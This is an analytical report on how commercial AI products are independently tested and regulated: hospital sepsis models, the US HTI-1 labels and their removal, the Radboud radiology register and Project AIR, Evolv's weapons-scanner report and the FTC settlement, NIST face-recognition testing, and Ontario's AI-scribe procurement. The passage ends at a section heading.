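Any hospital that stores its scores has the same kind of data, and even a small one may have enough patients. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, enough to estimate the AUC at between 0.86 and 0.92. A single hospital of that size could collect as many cases in about a year, enough to clearly show a gap as large as the one at Michigan.

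Staff are probably the scarcer resource. Someone has to extract the records, choose a definition, remove the late predictions and check a sample of cases by hand. The published tests come mostly from universities and large health systems that employ people to do this. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Skipping the test is riskier when a hospital trains the model locally, because Epic's published figures don't describe the resulting version.

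### The federal disclosure rule

A hospital that can't run its own test has to rely on what the vendor discloses. For nearly two years, US rules set a minimum for that disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of hospitals use certified products.

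The HTI-1 rule, which ONC finalised in late 2023, was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in these products. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. These covered who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks and keep the information up to date.

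With a label like this, a careful buyer might have noticed that Epic's AUC was based on billing codes. But the rule did not require anyone outside the company to test the figures, and it gave the information to users, not to the public. In February 2025, after the rule had come into force, Wong and colleagues got Epic's figures for the revised model on a video call with two people at the company. Dutta and colleagues cite a document on Epic's customer website and give a slightly different range, 0.84 to 0.88.

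There is little evidence that the rule changed what hospitals bought or how they used it. In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the AI labels, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing them. Some commenters replied that the labels were for the people who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software. Low use by clinicians doesn't show that the labels are useless to buyers, who need to read a label only once, before signing.

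The final version, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. ONC retreated on much of the rest, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but it still abolished the labels and the risk-management duty, effective 28 December 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the $1.55 billion that ONC expects to save, but that figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show what the labels cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes.

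ONC said algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and for federal anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic points out that many prediction tools inside electronic records fall outside the device rules. It advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large health system may be able to insist on that, but a small hospital that depends on one vendor for its whole record system has much less bargaining power and is also the least likely to have staff who can test the model themselves.

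## Medical-imaging AI: product registers and side-by-side tests

The University of Michigan tested a product that its hospital already used, but a radiology department that wants software to read scans has to choose before it has any results of its own. By 2026 it had more than 300 products to choose from. To help with this choice, researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, built a public register of the products on sale in Europe and ran competing products on the same images.

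### The Radboud register

Work on the Health AI Register began in 2019, when companies were launching radiology AI with promising claims and hospitals often couldn't tell which products they were allowed to use. Kicky van Leeuwen, then a doctoral student at Radboud, describes the start in *Validatie en implementatie van commerciële AI-software in de radiologie* (2023), an article for the NVvR, the Dutch society of radiologists. The team soon had a list of a hundred products and put it on a website, first called AIforRadiology.com, because the market was changing too fast for a journal article.

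Every product on the list has a CE mark, which a medical device needs before a company can sell it in the EU. The version on Grand Challenge's *Radiology* page has 244 products. Each entry gives the body part, the type of scan, what the software produces, and its risk class in Europe and the United States. It also shows whether the information came from the vendor or from public sources, and whether the certification has been verified. For MRCP+, which measures bile ducts, the information comes from public sources, the European class is unknown and the certification is unverified.

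Most of the information comes from vendors. For *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a study of the first 100 products, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) got details from the vendors of 74 and relied on public sources for the rest. Europe had no public database of certificates, so the team asked vendors for copies. It could not determine the risk class of 15 products, and some companies refused to appear on the website.

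A product can have a verified certificate without any outsider having looked at it. Companies certify their own class I devices, the lowest-risk group, which included 32 of the 100 products. Another 53 were in class IIa, where an outside body audits the company and assesses its validation results. Products for the same job, such as finding blocked arteries in the brain, were sometimes in different classes. European rules that took effect in 2021 were expected to move most of this software into class IIa or higher.

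The register's staff check paperwork and collect studies, but a listing does not mean they have tested the software. Van Leeuwen also works as an adviser on buying AI, which gives her a stake in the market but no obvious reason to favour one product.

### Accuracy, benefit and who paid

Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of the 100 products. They searched a medical database and the vendors' websites, and asked the vendors for papers. They counted a paper if it named the product or company and reported results on human data that had not been used to train the software.

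Some of the 64 products may have been tested, and some had presumably passed an outside audit, but hospitals had no published test of them to read. About two-thirds of the products with a known launch date had come out since the start of 2018, which left little time to publish.

The other 36 products had 237 papers between them, which the team sorted into six levels by what they measured. Level 1 covers whether the software works technically and could be useful in a clinic. Level 2 covers accuracy, the subject of 65% of the papers. Level 3 covers whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the software, level 4 whether it changes treatment, and level 5 whether patients live longer or better. Level 6 covers how the software's costs compare with its benefits.

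Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the study for products that were on the register in March 2023. The percentages of papers in this table's second column cover only the 421 papers added since the first study.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with a paper at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% |
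| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Papers that followed patients forward in time | 19% | 16% |

Among the 85 products in both studies, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, so the rise in the number of products with evidence isn't just a result of weak products leaving the market. Many products still had very little evidence, since 39% of all those on the 2023 list had only one to three papers.

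A product can reach level 3, and so count toward the 31%, through a study in which radiologists read old scans with and without the software. Such a study is more informative than a test of the software alone, because radiologists may ignore correct alerts or trust wrong ones. But no patient's care changes in the study, so the 31% is not the share of products shown to improve patients' health. Antonissen and colleagues cite two large breast-screening studies, MASAI and PRAIM, as stronger evidence, but say such work is still rare outside breast imaging. Both studies came out too late to be included in the count.

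Not every product needs evidence at the higher levels. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that proof of accuracy may be enough for software that only takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, and that a bigger trial would mostly raise the price.

The reviews counted a paper as independent if the vendor had no part in writing or funding it. More than half of the newer papers did not meet that definition. A company can choose which results to publish, though vendor-funded studies can still be sound. Neither review compared their results with those of independent studies.

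### What regulators make public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its own list of AI products. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025, 331 of them in that year. Unlike its European counterparts, the FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence for each device.

Many of these summaries leave out basic facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices the FDA had cleared by 2023. Only 53% of the summaries gave the study design, 47% the number of cases, 18% the test sites and under 5% the patients' demographics. The median reported sample size was 300, which may include only a few dozen people with the disease.

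The gaps persisted in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised that year had summaries with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and about 15% had summaries that gave patients' race or ethnicity.

Evidence of benefit to patients is much scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes a search of public databases for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list. The researchers could link 34 devices to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Three of the 1,357 had been studied for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that radiology had the lowest share of devices with registered trials, at three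 of 1,059.

These figures cover only registered trials. The study's count of 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications presumably includes only publications from those trials, since the European reviews found hundreds of papers on far fewer products. The researchers acknowledge that the FDA may hold evidence that the public can't see. But most devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, not that patients do better.

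In Europe, companies have to submit clinical evidence to get a CE mark and then monitor how the product performs, but they don't have to publish the evidence or the monitoring results. Van Leeuwen's team hoped that EUDAMED, the EU medical-device database they expected in 2021, would change this by including the data behind each CE mark. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a study of 14 higher-risk products on the Radboud register, later looked for them in EUDAMED and found no entry for several, including the chest X-ray reader Annalise Enterprise CXR.

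*Identify current AI systems*, a guide from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), lists the six parts planned for EUDAMED: companies, devices, certificates, clinical studies, safety incidents and market surveillance. With public records of devices and certificates, the register's staff would not have to ask vendors for copies. Those records would not show how accurate a product is, and in July 2025 Antonissen and colleagues wrote that the clinical evidence behind CE marks was still not public.

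### Project AIR

Even a product with several good papers is hard to compare with its rivals, because each vendor's figures come from different patients. In Project AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reviewed), the Radboud team tested competing products on the same X-rays. The results appear in *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024).

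The team chose two tasks: estimating a child's bone age, which doctors use to assess growth, from a hand X-ray, and finding lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on chest X-rays. Seventeen products on the market in 2022 were eligible, and nine, from eight vendors, took part. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* gives 17 as the number of vendors invited, but in the paper it is the number of products.

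The images came from seven Dutch hospitals. The team kept the main test images confidential so it could reuse them to test new versions. Oxipit, one of the companies tested, says vendors had no control over the data or what the researchers published.

Three to five experts set the correct bone age for each of 326 children. The two products, BoneXpert and Vuno's Med-BoneAge, had typical errors of 0.63 and 0.57 years, or about seven months. Fourteen human readers, who each saw images from a random subset of 95, had a typical error of 0.68 years. The difference between the readers and the products was too small to rule out chance. AuntMinnie wrongly reported in its opening sentence that the two products fell "short" of human readers.

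For lung nodules, a chest radiologist set the correct answers using CT scans, which show nodules that an ordinary X-ray can miss. Of the 386 patients, 144 had at least one nodule. Seventeen radiologists and trainees read a random subset of 140 images. Four of the seven products ranked patients better than the average reader did:

| | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.93 | 0.91–0.96 |
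| Annalise.ai | 0.90 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Oxipit | 0.88 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Milvue | 0.86 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Average human reader | 0.81 | 0.77–0.85 |

The products from Infervision, Siemens Healthineers and Vuno showed no clear difference from the readers.

A buyer could learn more from this table than from the vendors' brochures, but it covers only accuracy. The software worked alone, whereas in most hospitals a radiologist would look at its output and decide. The table also averages the results of human readers with very different experience, so it doesn't show that Lunit's product is more accurate than a good chest specialist. And 37% of the patients had a nodule, far more than in ordinary practice, so a much smaller share of alerts would be correct in a hospital.

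The AUC also doesn't reflect the threshold a product uses, which can greatly affect its results. In a British test published in May 2026, Maiter and colleagues ran seven products on 5,235 chest X-rays from one centre, as AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports. They included X-rays taken for any reason, and only 1.4% of the patients had a cancer visible on the image. The AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, much like those in Project AIR. But when each product had to give a yes or no, sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, or roughly 15 to 56 of 72 tumours. The share of alerts that were correct ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%.

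A study tested seven AI products for detecting lung cancer, all of which had a CE mark, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026). Three found more tumours than the radiologists' original reports had, and four found fewer. The researchers anonymised the results, according to the blog of RT Medical, a software company, so hospitals can't tell from the study which three found more.

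### Vendors who stay away

Eight of the 17 eligible products did not take part in Project AIR, and participation in other tests has varied widely. The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation* reports that British researchers invited 25 companies to a comparison of software that looks for diabetic eye disease, and eight accepted. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, which used children's X-rays, reports that three of four vendors took part and that the fourth, AZmed, declined.

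Voluntary public tests create self-selection bias. A vendor usually has some idea of how good its product is, so it can enter for the free advertising when it expects to do well and otherwise stay out and keep relying on its own figures. The tested products will then look better than the market as a whole.

In Project AIR, four of seven nodule products (57%) beat the average reader, but the missing products could change that share substantially. If all eight were nodule detectors, the true share could be anywhere from 4 in 15 (27%), if none of them would have beaten the average reader, to 12 in 15 (80%), if all of them would have. The bias probably raises the published share, but some vendors may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to performance. A market leader has little to gain from a test, and a small company may not have the staff to prepare its software for one.

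The bias from vendors staying out of the test matters for conclusions about the whole market or about a product that wasn't tested. It doesn't affect the results for the named products in the same way. Lunit's 0.93, for example, is still a fair measure of its software on those images.

Letting vendors withdraw after seeing their scores could also bias the published table, because only the satisfied ones would remain. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, recommend admitting only companies that agree beforehand to publication under their own names, and publishing the list of every company invited. Some of these authors ran the British eye-screening test, so they are partly defending their own method.

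Their example of what to avoid is an American test from 2021. Seven products for diabetic eye disease caught between 51% and 86% of the patients who needed a referral, and did worse than the vendors had reported from their own tests. The researchers withheld the product names at the vendors' request, so clinics could not tell which products were poor. Anonymity may persuade more vendors to take part, but it removes most of the results' value to buyers.

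### Using the register to organise a test

On its own, the register mainly helps a hospital draw up a shortlist. The hospital can see which products are on sale for a given task, whether someone has checked their certificates, and what researchers have published about them. This is useful because vendors' websites often don't state whether a product has a CE mark. The register also made it possible to count the products without published evidence. There is no good way to tell whether that publicity led vendors to publish more, because stricter European rules arrived in the same period and the products had been on the market longer.

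A list of this kind also shows researchers which products could have been included in a test. Without one, readers of Project AIR's comparison of nine products could not have known that eight more were eligible. Cleland and colleagues recommend searchable public databases for this reason. Other researchers have already reused the Radboud data, for example in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a 2026 review of the evidence for software that reads lung-screening scans.

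Test results go out of date faster than a product register does. Project AIR tested products that were on sale in 2022 and published the results in January 2024, by which time vendors could have replaced those products. In *Lung nodule detection on X-ray* (September 2024), Besouw announced a second round of lung nodule tests and invited both new vendors and those with updated versions. Keeping the test images confidential allows them to be reused, which makes repeating the test fairly easy if vendors agree to take part.

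Buyers could press vendors to take part in open comparisons. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that radiology departments may one day refuse to buy from a vendor that hasn't been through one, and van Leeuwen would like insurers to use the results when deciding what to pay for. A vendor that stayed out would then lose sales, so even a company with a mediocre product would have a reason to enter.

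## Laboratory tests: Evolv's weapons scanner and face recognition at NIST

The security company Evolv Technology had far more control over a 2021 test of its weapons scanner than the vendors in Project AIR had over their own tests. Evolv paid for the test, helped write the criteria and edited the report, and the public version left out the worst results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software under rules that give developers no such influence.

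### What Evolv claimed and what the test found

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner for places such as stadiums, schools and hospitals. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and material of the objects people carry, and software to tell weapons from phones and keys. Evolv's selling point was that visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets. In 2021 Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

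In October 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evaluators from sports and event venues rated it from 0 to 3 on each of a long list of requirements. NCS4 published a 25-page report in March 2022. Evolv publicised the overall score of 2.84, and Rick Abraham, an Evolv executive, called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party" in *NCS⁴ and Evolv Express®*.

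There was also a 52-page version, which Evolv offered only to security professionals who agreed to keep it confidential. In 2022 IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, obtained it through a public records request. The release was a mistake, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. The documents gave these results by weapon:

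| Weapon | Detected |
|---|---|
| Many types of gun | 100% |
| Micro-compact pistols | 92% |
| Large knives | 58% overall, and 0% for some knives |
| Anything made of non-ferrous metal, such as aluminium | None, according to an evaluator's comment in a draft |

The scanner missed 42% of 24 walkthroughs with knives, which means it caught 14 and missed 10, a detection rate of 58%. IPVM gives the rate as 53%, which doesn't fit those numbers. With so few attempts, the true detection rate for the same mix of knives could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. The scanner would do much worse than 58% at a venue where people carried the knives it never caught in the test. IPVM adds that NCS4 ran the test at one of the scanner's highest sensitivity settings, so a venue using a lower setting should expect more misses.

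The gun results are better but also come from a small number of trials. NBC Chicago reports that the scanner missed micro-compact pistols on two passes, which implies about 24 attempts at a 92% detection rate. Even if the scanner had caught a gun on all 24, the true miss rate could still be as high as one in eight by the rule of three.

The evaluators gave knife detection 1.3 out of 3 and recommended "full transparency to potential customers". The public report omitted both the score and the advice, and combined knives with seven other items into a single score of 2.7 for ferrous weapons. The other seven must have averaged about 2.9. Knives had even less effect on the overall score of 2.84, because an icon warning of a lost connection counted as much as knife detection.

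### Evolv's part in the report

IPVM also obtained emails between Evolv and the testers. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, Evolv paid for the test and sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches, listed at $10,000 each. Two people familiar with such tests estimated that the test cost about $20,000. The public report did not mention the payment or the sponsorships.

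Evolv drafted the scoring criteria from an NCS4 template and delivered the final version the day before the test. The criterion for knives was only that the scanner "is capable of detecting" ferrous blades longer than five inches, with no minimum detection rate. The test did not include laptops, umbrellas or tumblers, although Evolv's scanners were known to give false alarms on such items.

When NCS4 sent Evolv a draft in December 2021, Abraham replied that "the results appear lower than expected". The report went through at least 14 versions. Using tracked changes, Evolv's staff deleted the knife score, a statement that the scanner did not consistently detect knives, and the comment about non-ferrous metals. They also changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and similar objects will cause false alerts. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief, Dana Loof, asked NCS4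 to delete a low score for the audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it. Loof later told IPVM that Evolv had never asked for changes to the scores, which seems to contradict that email.

NCS4 said it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, had not altered any ratings, and had left it to the evaluators to approve changes to their comments. It also said its reports were "not research output or a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised this report as "third party validation".

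Evolv did not dispute the results but argued that publishing them would give attackers a "blueprint" for getting past security. That is a good reason to withhold which knives got through, as BBC News did, but a much weaker reason to withhold the overall rate. An attacker would learn from that rate only that a knife is more likely than a gun to get through, and a school deciding whether to buy the scanner needs to know this.

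The evaluators seem to have done their job, since they found the problem with knives and recorded it. The public didn't hear about it because the company that paid for the test also had a say in what to publish.

### Results in schools and on the subway

In March 2022, the month the public report came out, the school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools, as BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports. That October, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had missed. Officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC. The district later cancelled its contract.

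NBC Chicago found two more stabbings, in Columbus and Buffalo, at schools in districts that had bought the scanners. Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners found five knives there but repeatedly raised alarms over laptops and other harmless devices. A miss rate can't be calculated from any of these cases, because nobody knows how many knives went through the scanners unnoticed.

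New York City police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. About 4% of scans produced a false alarm, far below the 50% in Utica. But only 9% of the 130 alerts were for knives, and the police would not say whether those were illegal weapons or pocket knives that passengers may carry.

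The trial's figures are not enough to show that it was "objectively a failure", as the Legal Aid Society called it. Guns are rare on the subway, so the scanners may have found none in 2,749 scans because nobody scanned was carrying one, or they may have missed several. The police could have checked by sending officers through with test weapons. They did not mention such a check in their four-sentence statement, or say how many officers were needed to run the scanners.

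### The 2024 settlement

In November 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv and a proposed settlement. The FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Evolv had told schools that a new, more sensitive setting would still miss some knives and might require extra staff. The company also advised them to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC called the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", in a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

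*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises a second charge, that Evolv promoted the report on the NCS4 test as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked to remove negative findings and sponsored NCS4's lunches.

The settlement order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make any claim that is not misleading and that it can support with competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. This is narrower than EFF's description of the settlement as a ban on any claims about detecting weapons, which led EFF to ask what Evolv would have left to sell.

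The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. It covered schools and districts that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, except those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. According to Evolv (2025), 65 customers were eligible and five cancelled. The company presented the 92% who stayed as a sign of satisfaction. Some of them probably were satisfied, and four had bought more scanners. But staying is weak evidence that the scanners work, because a school that cancelled got no refund for past payments and would have had to find a replacement.

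Evolv paid no fine. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the law the FTC relied on in this case allows orders about future conduct but not the recovery of money. The commissioners disagreed even about the right to cancel. Holyoak objected that it rewrote existing contracts, while Ferguson supported it but thought it was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

Evolv admitted no wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*, the company said the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" and had objected only to old marketing material. The FTC did not try to take the scanner off the market, but it alleged that the scanner had missed weapons in schools.

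Evolv now lists several later tests, including ones by the Transportation Security Administration and a Department of Homeland Security laboratory. The reports are available only to authorised bodies on request, or to customers and prospective customers under a confidentiality agreement. Without the reports, a list of testers is weak evidence. BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story* recalls an earlier claim by Evolv that the UK government had tested and approved its technology, which the BBC found to be false. Evolv has still kept growing, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

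### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's tests are free and open to developers anywhere. NIST runs the submitted software on photographs that the developer never sees and publishes the results for every algorithm. NIST doesn't need to know how the software works, so developers can take part without giving away trade secrets. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, points out that NIST does not certify products.

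The simplest task is verification, such as checking a traveller's face against a passport. The software compares two photos and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, it declares a match. It can make two kinds of error:

- **The false match rate** is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly declares a match.
- **The false non-match rate** is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it fails to match.

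Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so NIST fixes the false match rate, for example at one in a million, and compares algorithms by how often they fail to match two images of the same person.

Searching a database is harder because the software compares one photo with many others, and any comparison can produce a false match. With a false match rate of one in a million, comparing a photo with those of 12 million strangers would produce about 12 false matches. For searches, NIST reports how often the software misses someone who is in the database and how often it returns a match for someone who isn't.

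The best algorithms make few errors on good photos. In July 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The leaders have changed since then. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one of a database of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 in a test that matches border photos with visa photos. Like Evolv's announcement, this is advertising, but anyone can check it against NIST's website. Buyers should still look up the error rates, because NIST publishes so many rankings that several companies can truthfully claim to be first in something.

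### Why police may get worse results

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns that its low error rates were achieved mostly with excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. A detective may have only a blurred still from a security camera. Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable lighting, angle, sharpness and other conditions.

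Outside that range, the software misses more people and can also match more of the wrong ones. Grother shows both error rates rising as a face turns away from the camera. In another example, an image of 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score with a photo of someone else. Police therefore can't assume that a bad photo will produce no result.

They may also use the software without a threshold, which NIST calls an investigation. The software then returns the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and a person reviews them. If the suspect isn't in the database, every face returned belongs to the wrong person, and the reviewer has to reject them all to avoid a false match. An error rate measured with a strict threshold doesn't measure how often this process identifies the wrong person.

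Accuracy also depends on who is in the photos. NIST's 2019 study of nearly 200 algorithms found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Grother gives a recent example, an Innovatrics algorithm with its threshold set for a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. At that threshold, when it compared photos of different men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about one pair in 24,000 if both men were born in Poland, but one in 1,550, about 15 times as often, if both were born in Ghana. A police force that knew only the average rate could badly underestimate the risk to some of the people it searches for.

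Finally, the force may not be running the version that scored well. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily, while two from 2014 failed. An old contract can leave police with software that is far less accurate than the latest algorithms. To find out how well its system works, a force would have to test its installed version on the kind of images its detectives use, and include in the test the people who review the results.

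### IntelliVision's claims and NIST's results

NIST's results provided a direct check on the advertising of IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face-recognition software went into home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". It also told potential trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

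NIST published test results for algorithms that IntelliVision submitted in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* reports that in December 2023, none of them was among the 100 best by false non-match rate. Their error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. The company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and variations it generated from them, though it had claimed to use millions of faces.

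A ranking is the right test of IntelliVision's claim to be one of the best, although a place outside the top 100 doesn't prove that software is bad, since the gaps between algorithms can be small. The bias claim was harder to assess because "bias" has several meanings. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) doesn't choose one. Because IntelliVision had not defined the word, it needed evidence for every meaning that a reasonable customer might take from it, including equal error rates across groups.

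The FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision in December 2024 and made it final in January 2025. For 20 years, the company may make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if competent and reliable testing supports them. It must also keep records of each test, including its method and the number of images and people, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

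IntelliVision's false claim also stood for years before the FTC acted, even though customers could already look up the company's results on NIST's website.

### The duty to have evidence first

US law already required these companies to have evidence for their claims. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and under a 1984 FTC policy, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. The FTC can therefore act against a company that lacked adequate evidence when it made a claim, without measuring the product's accuracy or proving the claim false. It can do so even if the claim later turns out to be true.

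A company can usually meet this duty with its own tests and need not publish them, so the evidence may stay hidden unless a regulator asks for it. A first offence often leads only to an order to comply in future. But breaking an FTC consent order could cost up to $51,744 per violation when the IntelliVision settlement was announced.

Workado, which sold the AI-text detector, based its accuracy figure on a test, but the test used the wrong kind of writing. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, made a claim that is much harder to check. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate at which the AI makes up something serious) of less than one in 100,000. To verify that, a checker would need a definition of "severe" and, by the rule of three, would have to compare about 300,000 summaries with the patients' records and find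 no severe errors.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's consumer-protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office said that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and that at least four major Texas hospitals had used the product. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain what any such figures in its advertising meant and how it had calculated them, or to have an independent auditor substantiate them. Texas did not publish its own error rate, so the public did not learn how often the software made serious mistakes. In Workado's case, the students' published results let the FTC give a specific lower figure.

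Most of these cases began under the Biden administration, whose FTC launched Operation AI Comply, a campaign against deceptive AI claims, in September 2024. In January 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and made Ferguson the FTC's chairman. That February, the law firm Faegre Drinker expected the commission to lose interest in racial bias but keep pursuing exaggerated claims about accuracy. The FTC did bring the Workado case that April, and in August it sued Air AI, which it accused of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn with its AI sales agents.

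The FTC became more lenient about AI tools that other people might misuse. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to direct the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The complaint was about what users might do with the tool, and Ferguson had opposed it at the time. At the start of 2026, companies still risked a federal case if they advertised an AI product with figures they couldn't support, but they faced less risk from the FTC if their product merely could help others deceive people.

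## Buying AI: Ontario's medical scribes and contracts for gunshot detection

The FTC acts on a false claim after customers have seen it, and often after they have paid. But a large public buyer can ask for evidence before it signs and write a performance target into the contract. Ontario's government tested AI software for doctors before approving it, and New York City's police had a 90% target in their contract for a system that listens for gunshots. Neither check worked well, because Ontario gave its test results almost no weight and New York's target didn't count false alarms.

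### How Ontario approved 20 scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the medical note. Its main attraction is less paperwork. In January 2025, OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the province's medical association, presented a trial in which family doctors and other primary care providers reported saving nearly four hours a week on administration (slides in Alliance for Healthier Communities, *Sustainable Implementation of AI Scribes in Ontario*, 2025). *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports that a US study of five academic medical centres found a smaller saving of 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care, or 80 minutes over 40 hours of patient care. However, the two studies did not measure the same tasks.

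Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, held a competition for places on a list of approved vendors. Clinicians can buy from the list at a discount but can use other products. In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the vendors out of 530 points, and those with at least 371 could join the list. Twenty vendors did, and the list took effect on 27 April 2025.

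Supply Ontario told clinicians in its launch notice, *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), that the approved AI scribes "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, called the list "a curated selection" and said documentation accuracy was one of the criteria, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025).

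A year later, Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, gave a much less reassuring account of how the vendors had qualified (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, 2026).

### Two simulated consultations

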